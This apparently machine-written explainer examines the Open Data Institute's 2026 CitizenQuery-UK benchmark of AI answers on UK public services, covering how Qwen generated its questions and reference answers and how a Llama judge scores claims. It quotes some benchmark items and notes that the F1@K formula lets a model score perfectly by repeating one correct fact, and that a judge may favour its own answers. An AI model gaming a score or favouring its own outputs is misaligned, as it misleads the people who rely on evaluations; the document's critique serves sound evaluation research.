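# The Open Data Institute's 2026 test of AI models on questions about UK public services

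## What did the Open Data Institute test, and why did it make news?

In February 2026 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a research body in London, published a test of how well eleven AI language models answer questions about UK government services. The models' answers were mostly correct, but accuracy varied widely between questions, and the answers were far longer than the questions required. The models almost never declined to answer or replied that they didn't know.

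The test uses CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions that a member of the public might ask, each paired with an answer that a model wrote from a gov.uk page. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* how they built the set and how the models performed on part of it.

Neil Majithia works at the ODI, which Sir Tim Berners-Lee and Sir Nigel Shadbolt founded in 2012 to promote data that anyone can use and share. Rajat Shinde belongs to a NASA data science office at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. The office became involved in a study of benefits and tax advice because Shinde did the research as a visiting fellow of the ODI. The ODI says the NASA office supplied three interns and much of the computing power. Shadbolt and Elena Simperl, the ODI's director of research, are also authors.

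The government launched gov.uk in 2012 to replace its departments' separate websites. The site explains, in deliberately plain English, things like who qualifies for a benefit, when a tax return is due and how to register a birth. The ODI treated it as the authority on these matters in its test.

### Models, chatbots and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM, or just model) is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of what came before. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its answers about Child Benefit, for example, depend on what it learned in training. Unless someone connects it to a search engine or gives it the relevant page, it cannot look anything up, and it may well give the old version of a rule that changed after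 its training ended.

A chatbot is a product built around a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a chatbot that has run on GPT-5.2 and other models. The company behind a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally doesn't see. The instructions might call for short answers or links to official sources. Many chatbots also search the web before answering. Two products built on the same model can therefore give different answers to the same question.

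A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Every model gets the same questions, so their scores can be compared, and anyone can repeat the test when a new model comes out. Majithia and colleagues write that theirs is the first benchmark for questions about government.

The researchers tested AI models directly, rather than the chatbot products built on them. They sent the questions through programming interfaces with what they call a basic system prompt, and they describe no web search in their set-up. However, their results list four OpenAI models under the name "ChatGPT", and the Open Data Institute's press release uses "models" and "chatbots" interchangeably. The press release does add that models used as chatbots draw on a wide mix of sources and do not reliably put official ones first unless somebody configures them to. It is not possible to tell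 from the benchmark alone how far its scores apply to the products on people's phones.

### From the advice office to the chatbot

Majithia and colleagues call the questions in their set "citizen queries", meaning people's questions about government policies, rules or services that are relevant to their own circumstances. The ODI's usual example is "How do I apply for Universal Credit?" (Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes). Many queries are more complicated, because the right answer can depend on the person's age, nationality or income, or on which of the UK's four countries they live in.

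People used to take such questions to an advice office, in person or by telephone. Majithia and colleagues cite a 2000 study of 27 British advice agencies, in which Marcella and Baxter found that people asked about debt, unemployment, HIV/AIDS and, in Belfast, terrorism and intimidation. In Ontario a decade later, Lambert found that most queries concerned subjects such as recreation and leisure, which had little to do with government. During the 2000s governments moved their information onto websites, and people began to put the same questions to search engines. Members of the public whom Reddick surveyed in 2005 much preferred searching online.

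Majithia and colleagues believe a second move of this kind is now under way, and that citizens are "without doubt" taking their queries to language models. The evidence supports this, but less strongly than "without doubt" implies.

The largest official survey, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), collected usable answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 59% of adults had used some form of generative AI in the previous three months. Of the users who answered online, 16% had used it for support with legal or financial issues, which works out at roughly 9% of all adults. This is the nearest thing to an official count of citizen queries, but the category is a poor match because it includes questions about mortgages and excludes those about driving licences. By comparison, 78% of adults had used at least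 one government digital service in the past year.

A second survey, by the legal charity JUSTICE and a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab, focused on people with legal problems. It questioned 3,287 people across the UK, of whom 1,428 had been through a legal dispute in the last two years. According to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), 233 of those 1,428 had discussed their dispute with a chatbot. The disputes were mostly about housing, employment, debt, consumer purchases and family matters, so they partly overlap with the ODI's subject. Some participants shared their transcripts. One had written "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit" and asked what to do. Another asked about their rights under the Equality Act if an employer withdrew a job offer.

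In the same survey, only 6% of the people who used AI relied on it alone. Many also tried search engines, government websites or family, and AI users were somewhat more likely than other people with disputes to have gone to Citizens Advice, the national network of advice charities, or to a legal helpline. This suggests that most used chatbots alongside other sources of advice rather than in place of them, which gives them some chance of catching a wrong answer.

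Neither survey counts people who get an answer from a model without going to a chatbot. Search engines now often place a summary written by a model above their links. Three-quarters of online adults read these summaries at least sometimes, according to figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Government Digital Service cites the figures in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), its post announcing the government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. Department for Education staff report in *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey?* (2026) that their material was appearing more often in AI-assisted search while visits to their pages levelled off or fell.

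Visits to gov.uk from ChatGPT rose 346% between January and September 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness* (2025). The department does not give a starting figure, and the percentage leaves out people who read the chatbot's answer without going on to gov.uk. The department also reports anecdotally that some businesses had begun asking its trade advisers to check summaries that an AI had given them.

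*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports an Oxford Internet Institute survey in which 70.8% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about public services, and 23.5% trusted them very much. More respondents, 90%, trusted online search. The 2,002 respondents came from an online panel. Nearly 59% had a degree and almost 93% had used a chatbot, so they were probably more at ease with the technology than the country as a whole. DSIT's survey, which used a much larger random sample, found that 74% of adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. The two results are compatible, because many people worry about a source in general but still accept its answers when they need one.

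### The release and the headlines

The ODI had run an earlier version of the test. *OpenGovCorpus*, a paper by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, presented 7,500 question-and-answer pairs, also drawn from gov.uk, at a workshop of NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. To score the answers, they checked whether each one suited the person asking, measured how close it came to the expected answer in wording and meaning, and had a model mark it pass or fail. They found that measures of similarity alone missed some answers that did not fit the asker's situation. They also reported strong gains when a model saw a few worked examples before the question. The February paper shows no such general gain, as some models did better with examples and others did worse. It used three times as many questions and a new scoring method, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other,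 but they show that a finding from one version of the test may not hold in the next.

The full paper is dated 5 February 2026. On 27 January, the government had announced work with two AI companies. The ODI opened its press release with that announcement and presented the research as a reason to ask whether chatbots can give citizens accurate information about government services.

The two deals have little to do with each other. DSIT chose Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help build and pilot an assistant for gov.uk. Anthropic says the assistant will give job seekers career advice, help them find training, direct them to the right services, and remember earlier conversations if they allow it. Ministers said in the UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* that using it would be optional and that they expected a pilot later in 2026.

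Meta contributed a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to pay for AI specialists to spend a year in government. Their projects include image-analysis software to help councils decide which repairs to do first, and offline tools for national security teams. None of the announced projects is a chatbot for the public. The scheme was not new, as the government was already inviting applications in July 2025, according to Think Digital Partners' *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government* (2025).

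The press release did not distinguish between the partnerships with Anthropic and Meta, which it described as "including pilots for AI assistants across public services". Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reported that both companies were developing assistants to help people find their way around public services, but only Anthropic was. The connection the ODI wanted to draw between its test and the partnerships was still fair. The eleven models it tested included Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and two of Meta's Llama models, and the government was about to offer people looking for work an assistant that used a Claude model. Anthropic did not say which version the assistant would use.

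Other news that week helped the test get coverage. The second International AI Safety Report had come out on 3 February, and Computer Weekly quoted its warning that even leading models still give "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates".

By the time the research reached readers of the trade press, its emphasis had shifted. The three accounts compare as follows.

| Source | On accuracy | On reliability |
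|---|---|---|
| Majithia and colleagues, the paper | average scores "reasonably high" | "high variance undermines utility" |
| Open Data Institute, the press release | "generally accurate" | "some answers are significantly wrong, undermining overall reliability" |
| Computer Weekly, the news story | "many correct answers" | models "unable to provide reliable information about key public services" |

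All three contain both halves of the result, but they differ in the order and strength of their wording. Majithia and colleagues write about variance in the scores and draw a conclusion about usefulness. The press release turns this into a statement about wrong answers. Computer Weekly opens with the inability to give reliable information and doesn't mention the many correct answers until its sixth paragraph. The Open Data Institute also gave a mixed account on its own web page for the research, writing that models of every type and size "can do the job" and, under the next heading, that they are "hard to rely upon".

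Much of the disagreement is about what "reliable" means. A model that answers nine in ten questions correctly has a good average, but that doesn't help the person who gets a wrong answer and usually can't tell that it's wrong. According to Computer Weekly, Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, argued at the launch event that trustworthiness should be judged from the position of whoever is relying on the information, not as a demonstration of what the technology can do.

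## Where did the questions and the reference answers come from?

Majithia and colleagues used a model, Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, to write both the questions and the reference answers. They gave it text from gov.uk one page at a time and told it to invent a person, a question that person might ask, and an answer that used only that page. They later scored the models they were testing against these answers, which no civil servant had approved. In its press release, the Open Data Institute calls the queries "synthetically generated" but, later in the same sentence, describes them as "real public-service questions", although no member of the public asked them.

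### From 2,781 pages to 22,066 pairs

The gov.uk home page leads to 16 broad topics, such as benefits or driving, which the researchers call domains. Each domain leads to narrower topics, called subdomains, such as Child Benefit. The researchers used a program to copy 2,781 pages, which gov.uk's reuse policy allows. These pages cover all 16 domains and 139 subdomains, with an average of about 20 pages per subdomain.

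They chose Qwen for its size and its command of language, and because the chip maker Nvidia had recently used Qwen models to generate a dataset of its own. Nvidia's choice shows that a large company trusted these models with this kind of work, but it is weak evidence of how well they summarise the rules on UK benefits.

The instructions to Qwen are short and fairly strict. It had to write answers in simple language, using only the page and no outside knowledge or assumptions. Questions had to be realistic and ask about "definite information only", which ruled out anything qualified by "may" or "might". This makes scoring easier, because definite answers can be marked right or wrong. But it leaves out much of what people take to an advice office, where the answer is often "it depends". The instructions also affect how to interpret the ODI's finding that models almost never declined to answer.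 If Qwen followed them, every question in the set can be answered from gov.uk, and a model that knew the site perfectly would have had no reason to decline any.

Models tend to write tidier questions than people do, so the researchers used posts from public forums, mainly Reddit, as a guide to phrasing. The instructions contain four worked examples in this style. In one, someone who has had a death in the family is "overwhelmed by all the admin" and asks what helped other people cope.

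The three finished questions that Majithia and colleagues print show little of this style. In one, a person asks how to find out "if my local council provides pest control services in Wales". The finished questions are also shorter, with an average of 120 characters, while the question in each of the four worked examples has more than 160.

A bigger difference from real queries is that Qwen could see the answer when it wrote the question. One gov.uk page is titled *Apply for financial help for an employee tax refund*, and Qwen's invented employer asks "How do I apply for financial help from HMRC?" (HMRC is HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority). A real employer who couldn't afford to pay the refund might not know that HMRC offers such help, and would describe the problem instead. Qwen's question already includes the fact that help is available, which probably makes it easier than the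 questions people actually type.

One of the worked examples is also a poor pattern to copy. In it, someone asks how to find out what council tax they owe and set up a repayment plan. The answer begins with "Yes", although this was not a yes-or-no question, and adds advice about water bills, which the person had not mentioned.

The researchers say Qwen produced nine pairs per page. For 2,781 pages, that would make 25,029 pairs, about 3,000 more than the finished set contains. The researchers say they removed generation errors such as blank values, which may explain the difference, but they don't give a breakdown. The printed instructions specify four pairs at a time, which doesn't fit with nine per page, so they may belong to a different version of the process.

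Each page produced roughly the same number of pairs, so a subject's share of the benchmark depends on how many pages gov.uk has about it. The page *Find out about pest control*, which is little more than one sentence long, counts for as much as a page about a benefit that millions of people claim. Majithia and colleagues note that some domains are much larger than others, and say this reflects the structure of gov.uk and not a bias in their sampling. That is fair, but it means a model's average score is an average over gov.uk's pages, which could differ a good deal from an average over the questions people ask.

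### The invented askers and the human check

Each pair comes with a persona, a description of the person supposedly asking the question. It gives their age group (five bands, from under 18 to over 65), education (five levels), digital literacy (three), profession (three), household income (three) and country within the UK (four). These fields alone allow 2,700 combinations, and the instructions also called for gender and role. The personas are meant to test whether a model can adapt its answer to the person. The researchers' printed template for prompting the tested models includes most of these details along with the question.

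Country is the most important of these fields, because many gov.uk pages apply only to some of the four nations. For example, the pest control page covers only England and Wales. The correct answer for a persona in Scotland is that the service isn't available there, and Qwen could produce that answer only if it used the restriction stated on the page.

The researchers also sort the questions into four types: procedural, instructional, informational and comparative. Procedural questions, about the steps in a process, are by far the most common. Procedural and instructional questions are hard to tell apart, so comparing scores between them would not mean much. For example, asking how to book a driving theory test counts as procedural, while asking how to apply for help from HMRC counts as instructional.

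Majithia and colleagues assert that each reference answer is "a perfect semantic representation" of the facts on gov.uk that answer the question, because Qwen had to work from the page alone. They also had three people review the same 100 pairs twice, chosen to represent the different parts of the dataset. After comments from an outside reviewer and some early test results, the researchers changed the instructions so that answers would be easier to digest and not send people to other authorities unnecessarily.

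This check helped improve the process, but it doesn't establish how good the finished answers are. The paper doesn't report an error rate for the 100 pairs or how often the three reviewers agreed. The sample is also less than 0.5% of the dataset. Even if the reviewers had found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 3% by the usual statistical rule of thumb, or some 660 faulty answers across the dataset.

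The researchers also ran a commercial tool, Cleanlab Studio, over the questions to look for toxic or biased language. It gave high bias scores to harmless questions. Of the ten with the highest scores, three were about workplace discrimination, and most of the rest asked for advice on immigration or welfare and named a country, such as Ukraine or Jamaica. The researchers ignored the scores but left them in the dataset.

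### How many questions did each model answer?

Computer Weekly described the research as "drawing on more than 22,000 LLM prompts". That number is the size of the dataset, and no model answered that many questions.

Majithia and colleagues divided their questions into three public parts and a private one. Keeping some questions private is sensible, because a developer could train a model on the public ones, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score. The first public part has 7,355 questions. The published total is 22,066, almost exactly three times that number, so it apparently leaves out the private part.

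| Models | Questions for each model |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B | 7,355 (the first public part) |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, o3 | 500 (a sample spread across the domains) |

The researchers attribute the smaller sample for OpenAI's four "ChatGPT" models to "API accessibility constraints", meaning limits on their access to the programming interface. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which anyone can download and run elsewhere, answered all 7,355 questions.

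Each model answered its questions twice, once zero-shot (with no worked examples in the prompt) and once few-shot (with three), for a total of about 107,000 answers. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were given far fewer questions than the rest. GPT-5.2 got 500 questions across 139 subdomains, an average of fewer than four each, which is too few to show whether it is weak on a particular subdomain such as Child Benefit.

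### Checking the reference answers against gov.uk

Majithia and colleagues print three pairs from the public dataset, all of which readers can compare with pages on gov.uk. The wording of those pages may have changed since Qwen processed them, and Qwen may have used a neighbouring page. But each of the three answers has faults that a change of wording is unlikely to fully explain.

The persona for the employer who can't afford a tax refund is a girl under 18. This is odd, because the researchers say they matched each question to a suitable asker and, for example, would not give a question about parenting to a minor. The answer to the employer's question has more serious problems than this mismatch.

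| Point | Reference answer | The gov.uk page |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Apply to HMRC | Normally, take the refund off the next payment to HMRC, and apply only if that does not cover it |
| Time to wait | "within 3 weeks", but "up to 10 days" with bank details | Within 3 weeks, with most refunds made in 7 to 10 days |
| Bank details | Appear to cause a delay | Make the refund faster |
| Agents | Can use an email form | Can apply for the employer, but HMRC can contact them only if the employer has authorised them |

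The timing is puzzling at first because the word "but" introduces ten days as if it were longer than three weeks. Qwen seems to have run together two separate sentences from the page, though a reader could probably work out what it meant. The missing first step matters more, since many employers could solve their problem by paying HMRC less next time, without applying for anything. The benchmark counts a claim as correct only if the reference answer supports it, so giving this advice, the best on the page, would lower a model's score.

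Another persona, aged between 46 and 65, asks how to book a driving theory test and what information to provide. The page *Book your theory test* lists a driving licence number, an email address and a credit or debit card. Qwen's answer includes the licence number but omits the email address, and it gives the payment options as "online or by card", although these aren't alternatives. It also omits the £23 fee for a car test and Northern Ireland's different booking service, but includes unrequested advice to study the official manual, practise with sample questions and become familiar with the rules of the road.

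The pest control question should have been the easiest, because the page only tells people to contact their council. Qwen wrote four sentences and gave that advice twice. It also wrongly said that people could find their council with Royal Mail's postcode finder. Gov.uk has its own tool that finds a council from a postcode, and it links to Royal Mail's finder for people who don't know their postcode. A model that correctly recommended the gov.uk tool would again disagree with the reference answer.

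Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate for 22,066 answers. But the researchers presumably considered these pairs representative of the set, and all three contain omissions or muddles. So a model's score partly measures how closely it agrees with Qwen's summary of gov.uk, and some answers that lose marks will be better than the reference. The scores still have some value, because much of each reference answer is right and all the models faced the same faults. But a low score on a single question is weak evidence that a model gave bad advice, unless somebody has checked the gov.uk page.

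### Did the test cover health?

Computer Weekly reported that models were unreliable on public services, and gave "health, taxes and benefits" as examples. The dataset has a domain for taxes and one for benefits, but none for health.

The domains are the topics on the gov.uk home page. The site's list of them, *Services and information*, has 16 entries, from benefits to working, jobs and pensions. None of them is health, but a few are close to it, such as "Disabled people", which covers carers and legal rights, and "Childcare and parenting", which includes giving birth. The researchers took their pages only from gov.uk, while advice on symptoms and treatment is mostly on nhs.uk, the National Health Service's site.

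The Open Data Institute's web page for the research lists "public health" among the subjects people ask governments about, and its press release mentions health among the things people ask chatbots about in daily life. These passages describe what people ask in general and don't give a result for health questions.

Gov.uk has government health guidance outside the topic pages, and other researchers have built a benchmark from it. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) introduced PubHealthBench, a set of more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on 687 documents from the UK Health Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting the public from infectious diseases and other hazards. PubHealthBench is a better starting point than the ODI's test for judging how well models handle official public health advice, though it doesn't test how they answer patients' questions about their own symptoms.

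### What happens when the rules change?

The reference answers Qwen wrote are not updated as gov.uk changes. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the site will make their benchmark out of date "almost immediately after release".

For example, in February 2026 the page *Check your driving test appointment details* had nothing about whose contact details should be on a booking. A later copy adds a rule that, from 12 May 2026, learners must have their own contact details on the booking and can't use their instructor's. A reference answer written in February could not include this rule.

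When a reference answer is out of date, a model loses marks for stating the new rule and gains them for stating the old one. Newer models are more likely to reflect recent changes, so they will tend to lose more marks the longer the dataset goes without an update. A future comparison between an old model and a new one on the same 7,355 questions could therefore understate the improvement.

The researchers plan to deal with this by updating the dataset in instalments and recording each set of changes, as programmers do with software. Their system, still in development when they published, would periodically list the differences from the previous version. It would have to distinguish changes in the rules from changes in wording. By June 2026, for instance, gov.uk's pest control page had been retitled *Report a pest problem* and mentioned wasps, rats, mice and bedbugs, but the advice was still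 to contact the council. Updating also makes it harder to follow progress over time, because scores from two versions of the dataset are comparable only if somebody runs the older models again.

They also plan to add questions in Welsh, since gov.uk is available in Welsh, and to test models that can search the web. In July 2026 the Open Data Institute's page for the research still described the original dataset and did not mention a later version.

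The Open Data Institute said in February that it was releasing both the code and the dataset. Majithia and colleagues link to a package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, which also has a package under the project's earlier name, OpenGovCorpus. The software takes the address of a government website, copies pages from it and generates question-and-answer pairs, so researchers in another country could build a benchmark from their own government's site. The paper gives no address for the dataset, and running the software on gov.uk today would not recreate it, because the pages have changed. Each row of the dataset includes a link to the gov.uk source and the date on which Qwen wrote the pair, so anyone who has the dataset can check it.

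## How does the benchmark score an answer?

Majithia and colleagues collected about 107,000 answers, too many for people to mark, so they adapted existing software to mark them. The software first checks whether the model answered the question. It then splits the answer into claims, small statements that can each be right or wrong, and has a judge model compare each claim with the reference answer. This produces a score from 0 to 1, called F1@K, and a measure of how much longer the answer was than the reference.

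### Did the model answer the question?

A small classifier, a model that only sorts text into categories, detects abstentions. Yuxia Wang and colleagues built it for *Do-Not-Answer* (2024), their study of how models respond to requests they should refuse. The classifier has six categories, four of which Majithia and colleagues count as abstentions.

| Category | What the reply does | Abstention? |
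|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Yes |
| Refuted premise | Points out a mistaken assumption and stops there | Yes |
| Dual perspectives | Sets out opposing views | Yes |
| Incapable | Admits to not knowing, or gives only general information when the question was specific | Yes |
| Disclaimer | Answers, but adds a warning or recommends an expert | No |
| Answer | Answers directly | No |

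The classifier also gives a confidence level for its choice, and a reply counts as an abstention only if that level is above 0.925. If a model replied that it didn't know, and the classifier labelled this an abstention with a confidence of 0.9, the software would score the reply as an ordinary answer. The software doesn't score abstentions, so they don't lower a model's average score.

These categories suit unsafe requests better than citizen queries. If somebody asks how to claim a benefit that no longer exists, telling them it has ended is useful, but a reply that did only that would count as an abstention.

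To test their software, the researchers compared 100 outputs from its stages with human judgments. They found that the classifier wrongly labelled about one valid answer in 150 as an abstention, an odd rate for a sample of 100. Most of the abstention rates they measured without worked examples were lower than this, so those few abstentions could all be mistakes. Missed abstentions matter more, because the finding that models almost never abstain depends on the classifier detecting abstentions. Its strict threshold makes it more likely to miss some, and the researchers don't report how many it missed.

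### Splitting the answer and checking the claims

The next steps come from two earlier methods. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues had models write short biographies and measured the share of facts in them that Wikipedia supported. They checked each fact separately because whole sentences were too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei and colleagues adapted the method into SAFE, which checks each fact with web searches instead of Wikipedia.

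Majithia and colleagues used SAFE's code to split answers into claims and FActScore's procedure to check them. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for both steps. It has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and they chose it because it was accessible and fast. Speed mattered because the model had to check about two million claims, assuming an average answer contains about 20.

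Take the question from the employer who can't afford an employee's tax refund. Someone splitting the reference answer by hand might find eight facts in it:

1. The employer needs a user ID and password for Government Gateway, the government's login system.
2. They can create these while applying.
3. They apply on HMRC's website.
4. An agent can use an email form.
5. The refund usually takes up to three weeks.
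6. It can take up to ten days if the employer gives bank details.
7. The employer's payments to HMRC must be up to date.
8. HMRC may otherwise reject the application.

Suppose a model's answer splits into twelve claims. Nine match something in the reference: apply to HMRC, do it online, have a user ID, have a password, create these while applying if necessary, use the email form if you are an agent, expect to wait three weeks, keep payments up to date, and risk rejection if you don't. The other three are that the employer should first try taking the refund off the next payment to HMRC, that they should keep a payroll record of the refund, and that HMRC charges £50 to apply. The judge compares each claim in turn with the whole list of reference facts and marks it as supported only if something in the list backs it up. If it does this correctly, it will mark nine as supported and three as unsupported.

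In a human check, the researchers found that the splitter usually produced two or three more items than a person would. They argue that this cancels out, because the software splits the reference answers in the same way. That is true if the number of extra items is the same for long and short texts. But if the splitter produces a quarter more items than a person, a reference of 8 facts becomes 10 and an answer of 24 claims becomes 30. The gap between them grows from 16 to 20, which makes the model look wordier than it was.

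### Why not use the whole page, or the web?

Majithia and colleagues treat gov.uk as the authority, so they saw no need for web searches, which could also bring in pages that are false, out of date or malicious.

The researchers didn't use the whole gov.uk page for marking because it is written for everybody. A page may give one rule for people under 18 and another for people who aren't British citizens, so a judge would have to work out which rules apply to the person asking. The researchers thought this would take a powerful and expensive model, with more chances for error. The reference answer is supposed to contain only the rules that apply, so a small model can compare an answer with it.

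This approach is cheaper, but it shifts the difficult step to Qwen, which has to do it when writing the reference answer. It also makes the marking stricter than FActScore's. A Wikipedia page is long, so a true statement about someone has a fair chance of being on it. The ODI's reference answers average about 500 characters and can leave out a lot of what gov.uk says on the subject.

### The formulas

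Suppose the reference answer contains K facts and the model's answer contains C claims, of which the judge marks S as supported. Then:

- precision = S ÷ C
- recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- verbosity, or ΔK = C − K

Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference answer supports. FActScore measures only precision, so a model can score well by stating only a few safe facts. Min and colleagues cite a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she became queen. They recommend publishing the score with the abstention rate and the average number of facts, and Majithia and colleagues report measures similar to both.

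Recall at K is meant to penalise omissions like the one about Mary. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average. F1@K comes from SAFE, which has no reference answer and sets K to the number of facts the researchers think a reader would want. The ODI team added the verbosity measure itself. It is positive when an answer has more claims than the reference has facts.

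With eight reference facts, the employer's answer and two others would score as follows.

| | 12 claims, 9 supported | 12 claims, 6 supported | One supported fact, 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall at K | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| F1@K | 0.857 | 0.6 | 1 |
| ΔK | +4 | +4 | 0 |

The last column shows a gap in the formula. Majithia and colleagues write that they adopted F1@K partly because a simpler measure would let a model "cheat" by repeating one correct fact. But recall at K counts supported claims without checking which reference facts they cover. A model that told the employer eight times to apply on HMRC's website would get a perfect score, with a verbosity of zero, unless the splitter removed the repeats. The researchers don't describe a step that removes them.

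Probably none of the tested models answered like that, but the same gap affects ordinary answers. The nine supported claims in the employer's answer cover only seven of the eight reference facts, because two facts were each split into two claims. The fact about bank details is missing, yet recall is still 1. If the software counted each reference fact once, recall would be 0.875 and the score would fall from 0.857 to about 0.81.

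The formula penalises a long answer only for its unsupported claims, although the researchers write that it penalises excessive verbosity. An answer with 20 claims, all of them supported, would score 1 against the same eight facts.

### What a score of 0.857 leaves out

In the employer's case, three of the twelve claims (25%) are unsupported and only one of those is false, so a score of 0.857 doesn't mean that 14% of the answer is wrong. The false claim is that HMRC charges £50. Keeping a payroll record is sensible, and gov.uk recommends first trying to take the refund off the next payment. The judge has no separate category for false claims, so all three lower the score by the same amount.

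Something similar happened with FActScore, even though it could draw on all of Wikipedia. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported statements by Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. They found a Wikipedia sentence that contradicted the statement in only 13 cases. The rest included opinions, things Wikipedia didn't mention, and mistakes by the human labellers.

F1@K also gives every claim the same weight. Min and colleagues list this among the assumptions behind their method. It does little harm for biographies but is harder to accept for advice about benefits or immigration. For example, two answers to the employer could each have eleven supported claims out of twelve, with the remaining claim being a slightly wrong form name in one and a false statement that small firms can't apply in the other. Both answers would score 0.957, although the second error could keep the employer from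 getting the help they were asking about.

Cautious answers may lose marks too, although the researchers want models to be more open about their fallibility. The classifier lets disclaimers through, and the splitter could then turn a sentence such as "check gov.uk for the latest rules" into a claim. The reference answer probably won't support that claim, because the researchers told Qwen not to send people to other authorities unnecessarily. Adding one such unsupported claim to an otherwise perfect eight-claim answer would lower its score from 1 to 0.94.

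### How reliable is the judge?

All these calculations assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. Majithia and colleagues write that their human check found "strong alignment" between the judge and people, with only minor differences. They don't say how many claims people checked or how often the judge agreed with them. Min and colleagues, by contrast, had two people label a tenth of their data and reported that the two agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the biographies.

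To support their choice of judge, the ODI team cite *OpenFActScore*, in which Lage and Ostermann (2025) repeated the biography test with freely available models as checkers. The table below shows the share of facts that people and Llama 3.1 judged to be supported.

| Biographies by | People | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 45.3% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 56.7% |
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 62.5% |

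Llama 3.1 ranked the three correctly, but its figure for the best one was 9 points too low. Lage and Ostermann found that Google's Gemma came slightly closer to the human figures overall, and recommended it for checking. These figures are also averages, in which a wrongly accepted fact and a wrongly rejected one cancel out, so a checker can get the average about right while making many individual mistakes.

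Llama 3.1 8B does less well in tests of individual verdicts. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gave 13 checkers about 1,600 statements, each with a document that either supported it or didn't. They scored the checkers by macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported statements and is different from F1@K. Random guessing would get about 50 out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67, compared with 78 for the larger Llama 3.3 70B and 86 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

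Small models can do better than this with the right training. In the same study, MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to check claims, scored 81. When Seo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training in checking claims, its score rose to 84. Giving models a few worked examples helped in nearly every case. So the ODI team could probably have had a considerably better judge of the same size and speed. They don't mention any extra training, and it is unclear whether they gave the judge examples. The appendix that they say contains the judge's full instructions has only the instructions for writing the dataset and for the models under test.

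A more recent study, *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026), tested Llama 3.1 8B on 2,035 scientific and medical claims, with five sentences of evidence for each. The model judged whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it or was insufficient, and was right 81% of the time. It recognised only 74% of the supported claims. It also wrongly marked as supported 32 of the 152 contradicted claims (about one in five) and 65 of the 1,025 claims with insufficient evidence.

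If the ODI's judge made mistakes at these rates, it would mark about seven of the employer's twelve claims as supported instead of nine, and the score would be about 0.7 instead of 0.857. But its task was easier, because it compared short claims in plain English with a short list of facts, while the claims in the other study came from research papers and clinical trials.

The ODI's results suggest that its judge was more generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an average F1@K of 0.87 without worked examples. Because recall can't be higher than 1, the judge must have marked at least 77% of the claims in an average answer as supported. A judge that recognised only 74% of supported claims would have been very unlikely to do that, even if every answer had been perfect.

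On average, the same answers had nearly 17 more claims than the reference answers had facts. The researchers don't report the average number of reference facts, but if it was about ten, a typical Claude answer had 27 claims and the judge marked roughly 21 of them as supported. It is hard to see how ten facts could support 21 different claims. Some of the claims may have been repeats or fragments of the same fact, although the researchers found that the splitter's items rarely overlapped. The judge probably also accepted some claims that were plausible but not in the reference answer. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as a checker, most of its mistakes were unsupported facts that it marked as supported.

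A lenient judge would partly make up for the short reference answers, because it would accept some true claims that they leave out. But it would also accept some plausible mistakes, which are the ones a member of the public is least likely to notice. The published scores could be too high for some answers and too low for others, and people would need to check a larger sample of verdicts to find out which.

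Another way to reduce the problem is to use several judges. *GauntletScore* (November 2026) describes a method that breaks each claim into parts and has more than one independent checker assess each part. The ODI team used a single judge and set it to choose its most likely response every time, which makes its verdicts repeatable but not more accurate.

### Did the judge favour its own answers?

Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the eleven models tested, so it marked its own answers. Majithia and colleagues warn that this may have made its score too high, but note that researchers disagree about how common such favouritism is.

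The closest match to the ODI's set-up is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026). They had twelve models give yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer met a single requirement, then compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no favouritism.

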